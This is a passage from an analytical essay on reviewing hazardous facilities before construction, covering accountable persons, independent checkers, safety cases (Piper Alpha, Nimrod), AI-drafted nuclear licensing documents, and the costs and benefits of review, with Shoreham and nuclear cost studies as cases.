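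The Lords committee recommended exempting smaller works from the approval process, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025). The government has started to do this. Mondaq's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate* reports that, since 1 September 2026, installers have been able to drill small holes for fibre-optic cables without following the usual procedure. The government is also considering lighter rules for most work inside flats and a wider exception for emergencies. The present exception covers only repairs, so an owner who urgently needs to replace a broken fire alarm system may have to make a full application first.

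Nobody can yet say whether Gateway 2 produces safer buildings, because by 1 November 2026 no new building that had passed it had reached the final assessment at Gateway 3.

### Why a named person might take more care

The argument for naming somebody depends on four premises:

1. The person knows about the hazard, or will find out in time.
2. People look harder for mistakes when they expect to answer for them.
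3. The person can change the design or stop the work.
4. If the person is careless, the consequences fall on them and not on somebody else.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of psychology research concluded that expecting to answer for a decision makes people think more carefully only under some conditions. People were most self-critical when they knew in advance that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who learned this only after making up their minds tended to defend what they had already decided. Much of this evidence came from laboratory experiments, so it applies only indirectly to engineers. Still, it is a good reason to name the accountable person before design work starts, and to question them about their methods as well as the result.

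#### Defensive paperwork

People who fear blame can protect themselves without making anything safer. Thomson Snell & Passmore reports that architects are worried about acting as principal designer because the role seems to make them answer for other people's work. The firm also reports that project teams are using more responsibility matrices, which are tables of who is responsible for each part of a design. A matrix could have helped at Grenfell by assigning the cladding to somebody. But a designer can also use one to prove that a problem was outside their job, even if they had noticed it. The firm's account is its impression of the industry and doesn't show how common either use is.

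Penalties can also give people a reason not to find out about hazards. A director can break section 206 only after obtaining information about a defect. The NRC's accuracy rule has a similar weakness. According to FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (2025), a company breaks one part of the rule only if it identifies information as having significant implications for safety and then fails to report it within two working days. The NRC partly makes up for this by separately requiring companies to have procedures for evaluating suspected defects.

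#### Signatures without power

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers discussed the matter privately. One of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice.

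NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice president in Utah signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

McDonald took the risk seriously and was willing to defy his employer, but the company could ask someone else to sign. An accountable person can stop the work only if a more willing colleague cannot sign in their place. The same applies to the vetoes over training that some AI developers give executives.

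#### Scapegoats and many hands

Prosecutors charged only one individual after the 737 MAX crashes, and he had little power over the design. Mark Forkner had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft and dealt with the FAA about manuals and pilot training. In October 2021 a grand jury indicted him for fraud, alleging that he had hidden the expansion of the MCAS flight software from the agency. He had told a colleague in a 2016 message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators.

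His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change, and that he was a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining counts.

The prosecutors failed to prove fraud, but the verdict doesn't settle who was responsible for the design. Forkner was easier to prosecute than the people who strengthened the software or kept its severity rating, because he had dealt with the FAA directly and written careless messages. If the law had required a senior executive to be named as responsible in advance, investigators would at least have known whom to question first.

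But naming an executive doesn't make that person guilty of other people's mistakes. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame for it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. At Grenfell, several firms made serious errors, and some relied on misleading information from manufacturers. A principal designer who had carefully checked a dishonest test report might have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. The law can still make one person responsible for asking who has checked each part of the design, which is a fairer duty than guaranteeing that nobody has made a mistake.

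### Senior managers in British banks

British banking has more experience of naming individuals in advance. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016, a bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management post, and must state in writing what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

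The Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run the regime, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation, and about 95% said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were reporting on themselves to their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

One enforcement case closely resembles a failed design review. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Five years later the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he hadn't done enough to make sure the supplier was ready before the move. The regulator had to prove only that he had failed to take reasonable steps in an area he was responsible for, not that he had lied or caused the fault himself.

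Regulators have punished few managers in this way. The regime also takes a lot of administration, and in July 2025 the government proposed reforms meant to halve the burden.

### What a useful designation needs

The person accountable for a design needs to know enough to question it. Nobody can personally check all 14,000 pages of an application like TerraPower's, so the accountable person should hear directly from the people who did the hazard analysis, including about what they still don't know. California's SB 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but a title alone would not have given those people the understanding of the models they needed.

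The person who answers for the design also needs the authority to stop work and the money and staff to fix the problems they find. The FAA's rule on accountable executives handles both well. English building law puts part of this duty on the client, who must allow enough time and resources for the project. Without enough of either, a principal designer who finds a problem may have to choose between delaying everyone and hoping the problem is minor.

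Disagreements should also go on the record. The presidential commission on Challenger found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. They could have learned this from a written objection attached to the company's recommendation. At the NRC, an employee can formally submit a differing professional opinion, and a panel reviews it. After an accident, investigators can use records like these to judge an accountable person more fairly, because they can see which warnings the person received and what the person did about them.

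## Who checks the documents, and how checking can become paperwork

The person responsible for a design usually wants it built, so most of the regimes described so far have someone else check the documents. But checkers can have their own reasons to approve a design, and they can sign without reading closely.

### Four tests of independence

Independence is easier to judge if it is split into four questions:

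- Who appoints the checkers? A manager who picks them can pick people who seldom object.
- Who pays them? The employees who checked much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf were on Boeing's payroll.
- What can they see? A checker who gets only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.
- Can they refuse? An adviser can warn against a design, but only someone who controls a hold point can stop it.

Few bodies fully pass all four tests. The NRC, for instance, can refuse a permit, but it recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. These fees are less worrying than they sound, because a company can't withhold them when it dislikes a decision.

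### Two bodies that can only advise

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is the expert group whose doubts about Fermi 1 did not stop the reactor from getting its permit. Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 and made its reports on applications public. The committee must advise the NRC's commissioners on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors, according to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

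The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988 out of concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The law, as quoted in Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites. This dual role makes an outside check especially important.

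| Test | ACRS | DNFSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The NRC's commissioners | The President, with the Senate's consent; at most three of the five members may belong to one party |
| Who pays | The NRC, from its own budget | Congress, through a separate appropriation |
| What it can see | Applications and the NRC staff's reviews of them | By law, whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary |
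| Can it refuse | No, the commissioners decide | No, the Energy Secretary decides |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board must review the design of a new weapons facility before construction begins, but under the same law, nothing the board does or fails to do may delay or prevent construction. The Department of Energy doesn't have to follow the board's recommendations, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* notes, but it must respond to them publicly. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the safety of its tritium plants at Savannah River, South Carolina. The board then asked for yearly reports on safety improvements there, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

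#### The reactor committee in 2026

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law allows, and to focus it on issues that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy". The committee had recently added experts to deal with new reactor types. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the order would force the committee to shed members just as those designs were arriving. Concentrating on new issues is a sensible use of a small committee, but somebody must first recognise which parts of an application are new.

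A bill drafted in July 2026 would go further. Under the House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), the committee could propose a review of an application, but could carry it out only if the commissioners it advises specifically asked it to. The commissioners would also choose the committee's chair, whom its members now elect. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC to explain the advisory committee's role in the 27 rulemakings under the executive order.

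#### The weapons board in 2026

The DNFSB lost its quorum of three in early 2025, and Patricia Lee has been its only member since that October. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report from Congress's investigative office, warned that a single member would have limited authority. According to The Spokesman-Review, after a year without a quorum, the board can give the department only nonbinding advice. Its formal recommendations weren't binding before, but they required the department to respond publicly.

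In July, Lee (2026) told Congress that the board's access problems were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, including some for meetings and reports that had been open to the board's staff for years. The board couldn't review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. It also asked for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions at Pantex from safety rules in 10 CFR part 830, the regulation that requires a safety analysis before construction. Officials replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

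The department's officials also said that some of the material was preliminary and that some of the meetings mostly concerned buildings outside the board's remit. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding a particular page, but they are much less convincing for withholding the analysis behind an exemption, because the board can't judge whether the exemption is safe without it.

The dispute was still going on in late November, when Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that the board had been denied schedules of highly hazardous activities. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for stronger oversight, criticised the White House in its *Virtual Briefing* (2026) for not nominating enough members.

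The DNFSB is formally the more independent of the two bodies, since the department it watches neither appoints nor pays it. But the reactor committee is probably now the more useful check, because it still has enough members to do its work. Outside appointment prevents a department from choosing friendly board members, but a President can weaken the board just as much by leaving its seats empty.

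### Piper Alpha and the end of the checklist

Until the 1990s, Britain regulated offshore oil platforms mainly through detailed rules, which government inspectors enforced by visiting the platforms. The Piper Alpha disaster led Britain to change this approach.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal disc. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift started the first pump without knowing that its valve was missing, and gas escaped past the disc and exploded. The fire spread to large gas pipelines connected to the platform and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

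Piper Alpha had a permit system meant to prevent this mistake. Workers had to fill in a form before starting maintenance, and the next shift was supposed to see it. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that people on the platform routinely failed to follow the procedure. He also found that the government's inspections in 1987 and 1988 had been too superficial to reveal how badly the company, Occidental, was managing safety.

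Cullen's report, published in November 1990, contained 106 recommendations. He argued that inspectors with a list of rules could check individual equipment but would miss how an accident might develop across a whole platform. Piper Alpha's crew had switched the diesel firefighting pumps to manual to protect divers near the water intakes, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. An inspector could have confirmed that the pumps worked and still missed this problem.

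He wanted each operator to write a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards, controlled the risks and given the crew a refuge from fire. The operator was to write it mainly to satisfy itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily to convince the regulator. An operator that writes mainly for the regulator can stop thinking about safety once the regulator is satisfied.

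Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for encouraging oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all his recommendations, and the first offshore safety case regulations took effect in 1993.

Under the current version, from 2015, the operator of a planned production platform must send the regulator a design notification early enough to take its comments into account in the design. The regulator doesn't have to approve the notification. The hold point comes later, when the regulator must accept a full safety case before the platform can operate. The notification gives the regulator's engineers a chance to object to, say, living quarters next to the gas compressors. An operator that ignores the objection takes the same risk as a chemical company that builds after unfavourable conclusions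 under COMAH.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel most likely escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct near a fuel tank.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team then completed it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In a review published in October 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

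#### What the hazard records contained

BAE's engineers were supposed to assess each hazard and record what controlled it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that work on them remained, and about 30% "unclassified". The records for many of these hazards contained little more than a vague recommendation to do more work.

One of the unfinished entries, Hazard H73, covered a possible fire near the hot-air duct, so BAE had identified the hazard but hadn't properly assessed it. The ministry's project team later rated the risk as tolerable without adequate grounds.

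The danger had built up over several design changes. The original aircraft, which entered service in 1969, already had a hot-air duct in that area. In the 1970s, engineers added a cooling system that kept hot air in the duct for much longer during flight. In the 1980s, they added air-to-air refuelling equipment, which gave fuel a new way to escape near the hot duct.

#### Why everyone accepted it

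Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a task to finish.

Each organisation also made it easier for the others to approve the work:

- BAE rushed its analysis. According to Haddon-Cave, it then deliberately kept the number of unfinished hazards from its customer at meetings in 2004 and gave the impression that the job was complete.
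- The ministry's team left the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision, and signed off BAE's work when it shouldn't have.
- QinetiQ didn't read BAE's reports properly and sent someone who was poorly briefed to a critical meeting. It still let its approval stand.

The three organisations' signatures weren't independent evidence if each signer relied on the others. A senior officer looking at them would still have had good reason to feel reassured, because all three organisations had apparently checked the aircraft. Treating the signatures as independent is like multiplying the failure rates of two alarms that share a sensor.

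QinetiQ was also more independent than its performance suggests. The project team chose and paid it, which is a weakness, but QinetiQ could still have asked for the full reports and withheld its support. The four tests can show whether a checker is free to object, but not whether it has read the documents. Somebody could have found that out by asking QinetiQ what remained unresolved in H73.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, concentrate them on the main risks, and have them written as far as possible by the people who operated and maintained the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the title wouldn't imply in advance that the equipment was safe.

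The Nimrod is an imperfect guide to reviews before construction because its safety case was written for an aircraft with decades of service. An unbuilt plant has no operating record that could lead people to assume it is safe. But a company with a long series of similar plants could assume that the next one will be safe because the others have always worked.

### Can an argument for safety find the dangers?

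Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format of safety cases is part of the problem. In a 2011 paper on their use in regulation, she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest.

Suppose an engineer has to argue that a relief valve will protect a chemical reactor. She collects the valve's certificate, the test results and the sizing calculation. All of these may be correct, but she has little reason to ask whether the reaction could produce a sticky solid that blocks the valve, because her task is to support the claim. A reviewer who reads her argument sees only the evidence she thought relevant, and is likely to check the calculation and miss the possible blockage too.

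Leveson wants engineers to assume that the system is dangerous and search for the ways it could cause harm, as they do in a HAZOP. She also wants the search to begin early enough to shape the design.

Supporters of safety cases have answered in three main ways. One is to include counter-arguments in the document. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on safety arguments, have developed a method in which authors record "defeaters", or specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the relief valve, a defeater might be that solids could block the inlet. The authors must then rebut it with evidence, change the design, or accept openly that some doubt remains. A reviewer can see which objections the authors considered, and an empty list is a warning. But authors can fill the list with weak objections that are easy to rebut, and they can't list a danger they don't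 know about, such as the chemical reaction that the owners of T2 Laboratories had never heard of.

Another answer is to have somebody else attack the argument. British nuclear operators have their own staff independently review important safety submissions and send the most serious ones to a nuclear safety committee that includes outside members. This works better if the reviewers receive the hazard records and the test failures along with the finished argument. The Nimrod had an independent adviser in name only, so appointing one is not enough.

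The third answer is to start the hazard analysis when design work starts and write the safety case from the results. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the standard method for setting out safety cases, warned against the "apologetic" kind, in which a team finishes its design and then looks for arguments to justify it. This answer accepts most of Leveson's criticism, and it is the most convincing of the three because a safety case is good for explaining why a design is acceptable but poor for finding its faults.

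There is little experimental evidence for or against safety cases. The major inquiries show that safety cases can fail badly, but they can't show how often one led engineers to fix a problem before it hurt anyone.

### Licensing documents written by language models

A safety document has traditionally been some evidence that its authors understood the plant, because it was hard to write a plausible one without that understanding. AI language models make this easier, which weakens that evidence.

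#### The Energy Department's trial

In 2026 the US Energy Department announced the results of a trial with Everstar, which sells an AI tool called Gordian. The tool turned preliminary safety documents for a gas-cooled reactor into one chapter of an NRC licence application, producing 208 pages in about a day. The department estimates a team of people would have needed four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

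Gordian searches a set of source documents and cites them in the text it writes, which reduces the risk of invented facts. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including what each section must contain and how the tool should check its own work. A specialist who reviewed the chapter thought it was about what one would expect of a first version. The department says the tool can also find gaps and contradictions between documents that human reviewers might repeatedly miss.

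The department acknowledged that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a safety limit from a normal operating range. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 5 to 7 bar and must never exceed 10. If a document gives 10 bar as the top of the normal range, operators could run the vessel with no margin. The error could be easy to miss because the sentence would look ordinary and the number would match one in the source.

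These results come from the department promoting the tool, and one specialist's opinion of one chapter is weak evidence of quality. The time saving also leaves out the work of the human experts who wrote the safety analyses that Gordian drew on. The trial mostly tested whether AI can reorganise an analysis for a different reader. In the longer term, the department also plans to have the tool generate preliminary safety analyses. This is a much more serious step because engineers are supposed to work out the hazards in those documents before construction.

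#### Guerra and Khlaaf's objections

The strongest published case against this use of AI comes from two safety engineers, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute. They argue that companies promoting AI for licensing misunderstand what the documents are for. Writing them is a way to make sure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control those risks. An engineer who has to explain why a pressure limit is 10 bar may discover that nobody knows the reason, which they could miss if an AI gave them a fluent explanation.

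Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that human reviewers will catch the mistakes in AI drafts. People tend to trust what an automated system produces, and a small error is hard to notice in text that otherwise looks right. They think checking the drafts carefully enough could take longer than writing the documents without AI. They cite a 2025 NASA review that found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate safety arguments. The review warned that automation changes the human's job in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

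Two of the results they cite are weak evidence about how accurate a tool like Gordian is now. One is a test of factual questions on which leading models scored below 50%, and the other is a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Both used models from 2024 or early 2025. The factual test also measured what models could answer from memory, whereas Gordian works from documents it can look up.

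The objection about understanding applies even when the document is accurate. The operator's engineers could have a perfect document and still not know what would happen if a pump failed, which they would need to know when one did. The same problem can arise without AI, because a company can just as easily buy its safety case from consultants and leave it unread. Haddon-Cave preferred documents written by the people who run the equipment, partly to prevent this.

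Using AI is easier to defend for moving settled facts between formats, or for finding two documents that give different values for the same pressure, than for deciding which accidents could happen. A regulator could test whether the responsible engineers understand the analysis by questioning them without the document in front of them and asking which hazards they considered and rejected.

Such questioning takes experienced reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports testimony that the NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. If applicants can produce hundreds of pages a day, the NRC may receive longer applications while it has fewer people who can tell whether the applicants understood what they submitted.

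## What reviews before construction prevent and what they cost

A review before construction takes time and money even when it finds nothing wrong. It is worth requiring only if it catches enough serious faults and finding them later would be much worse.

### Four claims and their weak points

The argument for reviewing a design before anyone builds it depends on four claims:

1. Some accidents do more harm than the company responsible could ever pay for.
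2. A fault costs less to fix on a drawing than in a finished plant.
3. Money already spent biases later decisions towards going ahead.
4. Reviewers can see the important hazards in the design.

#### Harm that a company can't repay

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before it. He thought the choice between them should depend on who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

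Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion that would do $1 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $3 million would prevent it. The expected harm is $10 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company can lose at most $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

But regulators often know less about a plant than its owner does. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best. His argument doesn't show when a regulator should step in. Compulsory insurance or an inspection before start-up could also deal with a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes, so the case for reviewing a design before construction has to rest on the other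 claims.

#### Paper or trial

A misplaced valve is cheaper to move on a drawing than in a finished plant, but the harder problem is finding out that it is misplaced. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people have become safer largely by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If regulators demand proof of safety in advance, they also prevent the trials that would have revealed dangers or better methods. The unexpected reaction at T2 Laboratories was the kind of danger that trials can reveal.

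Wildavsky's objection is persuasive where mistakes are small and people can recover from them, but much weaker where one mistake could poison a town. He accepted that prevention makes sense for dangers people can predict well. A builder can also combine small trials with advance review, as Kairos Power did with its Hermes reactor, a small trial before a larger plant that still needed a construction permit.

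#### Money already spent

Justice Douglas made this claim in his dissent on Fermi 1. But a decision to finish an expensive project isn't necessarily biased. If a plant has already cost 1,000, needs another 100 to finish and will then earn 150, the owner should finish it, even though the project will lose 950 overall. Bowen and Radzicki (1991) add in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* that the costs a company expects to face only if it stops may also be crucial to its decision.

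It may not matter much for safety whether the pressure to leave a plant alone comes from faulty reasoning or a correct calculation. Either way, a regulator that asks for a major change at the end of a project faces a stronger argument against the change than at the beginning.

#### What nobody can see yet

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the most serious difficulty for these reviews. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Reviewers who examine a design before construction can therefore have it changed at the lowest cost, but they also know the least about its harmful effects.

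Collingridge was mainly concerned with how whole technologies affect society, and his dilemma is less severe for a plant that resembles earlier ones. Reviewers already know, for example, that a reactor can lose its cooling. But no early review could have examined the Flixborough bypass or the stronger version of MCAS, because both were added later. How much a reviewer can foresee depends heavily on experience with similar designs and on how closely the builder follows the plan.

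### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a planned plant has a 20% chance of having one serious design fault, and that a review would find half of such faults. Fixing the fault costs 10 while the plant is still being designed and 200 after it is built.

Without a review, the expected repair cost is

0.2 × 200 = 40.

With a review, there is a 10% chance that the builder fixes the fault on paper and a 10% chance that it has to fix the fault later:

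(0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 200) = 21.

The expected saving is 19, so the review and the delay together must cost less than that. If the review costs 5 and each month of waiting costs 2, the review is worthwhile for the builder as long as the wait is shorter than seven months. A company racing a competitor would assign a higher cost to each month.

The saving depends heavily on the assumptions. If reviewers find only one fault in ten, it drops to 3.8. If the company has built the same design many times and the chance of a serious fault is only 2%, the saving is 1.9, which is a good reason to review repeat designs more lightly. Reviewers can also demand changes that a sound design doesn't need. If they do this to 30% of sound designs, at a cost of 10 each time, the expected waste is 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4.

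So far the example assumes that somebody finds every remaining fault before it hurts anyone. Suppose instead that one in ten of the faults left in finished plants causes an accident costing a further 2,000. The review then prevents an additional

0.1 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 20

of expected harm, and its total value rises to 39. Much of that 20 would fall on other people, so a company that calculated only its own costs would buy too little review.

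The share of faults that reviewers catch is the hardest number to find. A regulator could estimate it by planting known faults in a sample design and counting how many its staff notice.

### Three costs that people often mix up

A review requires the applicant to pay the regulator's fees, prepare paperwork and wait for an answer. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design certification. Much of that money paid for engineering and tests that a careful company would have needed anyway, so the figure overstates the cost of the review. The wait is easier to measure, and applicants for recent American reactor permits waited between one and two years.

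The cost of a safety feature is separate from the cost of waiting for approval. A second sensor or a thicker wall costs the same whether the regulator takes a day or a year to approve it. If the feature isn't worth having, the problem is the standard that requires it, and a faster review won't fix that.

A rule change during construction is often the most expensive case. The builder may have to tear out finished work, paying 200 for a change that would have cost 10 at the design stage, even though the regulator had approved the original design. A review before construction can reduce this cost if the regulator then agrees not to require changes to the approved design, as the NRC largely does under Part 52 of its rules.

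### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant, on the north shore of Long Island, incurred all three kinds of cost and never sold any electricity. The New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) records that the plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), kept raising its estimates.

| Date | Planned size | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
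| 1965 | Preliminary plan | $65–75 million | Not given |
| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973, construction permit | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final | 809 megawatts | $5.6 billion | Major construction finished in 1983 |

The Shoreham nuclear plant's final cost was ten times the 1973 estimate, over a period when consumer prices somewhat more than doubled. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* put the overrun at almost 75 times the original budget. That comparison is unfair because the original budget was for a preliminary plan, and LILCO later chose a much larger plant.

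About $2 billion of the total was interest and other borrowing costs. New York's Public Service Commission blamed $1.4 billion on management errors and refused to let LILCO charge customers for it. LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety requirements that kept getting stricter. The Comptroller's figures don't show how much went to new safety features and how much to redoing work.

#### An evacuation plan nobody would write

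A dispute over evacuating the area after an accident ended the Shoreham project. The licensing board had considered evacuation before construction and found LILCO's emergency planning adequate for that stage, as LILCO (1983) pointed out in a legal brief. The head of the Suffolk County government had urged the board to license the plant at once.

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted in an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC responded by requiring state and local emergency plans before it would issue an operating licence. Shoreham was about 87% complete by early 1981, when opponents asked the NRC to suspend its construction permit. Suffolk County agreed in September 1981 to write a plan, abandoned the agreement five months later, and in February 1983 resolved that no plan could protect its residents.

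LILCO carried on. Its backup diesel generators failed a test in 1983, and the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* notes that the problem affected many plants. In August 1985 LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5% of full power, which contaminated the fuel and parts of the plant. Its managers believed a full licence was likely and further delay would only add to the cost.

In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could evaluate an emergency plan written by the utility alone if local governments refused to take part. A federal appeals court upheld the change. Chief Judge Levin Campbell explained that it let the agency presume that officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 4–0 to let Shoreham run at full power, but LILCO had already agreed to sell the plant to New York State for $1. Closing and dismantling it, along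 with the associated taxes and other costs, added about $965 million. LILCO's average household customer paid $424 towards the plant in 1994.

#### Did the money decide?

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, treat Shoreham as a case of escalating commitment, in which an organisation keeps putting resources into a failing project. The clearest sign of this is the low-power test, which LILCO ran without the county's cooperation on evacuation. The test contaminated the reactor, which made it more expensive to abandon.

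However, LILCO also had forward-looking reasons to continue. It could hope to recover the cost of a working plant from its customers, whereas cancelling Shoreham would have left it with billions in debt and no plant to run. This is the kind of stopping cost Bowen and Radzicki describe, so we can't tell from LILCO's behaviour how much of the pressure to continue came from bias.

In a February 1987 letter to the NRC's commissioners, lawyers for opponents claimed that the sole purpose of the rule change was to get reactors such as Shoreham and New Hampshire's Seabrook licensed. The agency said it was following an approach that Congress had adopted in 1980. Both accounts could be partly true, but the NRC would have had much less reason to write the rule if no finished plants had been waiting for it. This looks like the momentum that Douglas warned about.

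The plant still closed, because the state and county had put no money into it and answered to voters who opposed it. Shoreham therefore supports a limited version of the sunk-cost claim, that money already spent puts pressure on the company and its regulator but doesn't always decide the outcome. Researchers chose the case because it went so badly, so it can't show how often this happens.

The case is also evidence against relying on the design alone, since the reactor's design could not have shown that the county would change its mind. The board could have asked for more than a preliminary emergency plan before it allowed construction. Applicants for a combined licence under Part 52 now have to submit full emergency plans at that stage.

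### Why reactors became more expensive

People who want lighter regulation often point to the rising cost of nuclear plants. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the largest historical comparison, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. It concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, because the cost trend differed so much between countries.

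Nordhaus blames much of the increase in American nuclear construction costs on the reaction to Three Mile Island. He writes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs rose sharply for plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, raised several objections:

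- Overnight cost leaves out interest, so it hides much of the harm done by delay.
- The French figures come to €73 billion, while a full account would be about €106 billion.
- Only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.
- Utilities had already made 40% of American project cancellations before Three Mile Island.

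The objection about interest matters most for judging reviews, because delay is one of their main costs and a study of overnight costs can't measure it. Despite the tone of the reply, both sides agree that costs depend heavily on conditions in each country and that Three Mile Island raised costs.

In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) also studied seven countries and found that costs went from falling quickly to rising quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. He argues that the world lost large benefits as a result. The rise began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't fully explain it, but the timing alone doesn't show what caused it.

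#### Inside the American plants

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that, across 107 American plants, overnight cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs. For three of the four standard designs with the most capacity, the first plant was the cheapest.

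They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering services and site supervision caused 72% of the increase in cost. According to the government database they used, the rise in indirect costs had many causes, including many new safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, and too little time between engineering and construction. The last of these is a reason to finish the design before building starts.

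To separate the causes further, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. For each material, they calculated

direct cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour).

Between 1976 and 1987, output per hour fell by about half for concrete and by about 40% for steel. If a worker earns $30 an hour and installs half a cubic metre of concrete per hour, labour costs $60 per cubic metre. If the worker's output halves, labour costs $120 per cubic metre for the same wall.

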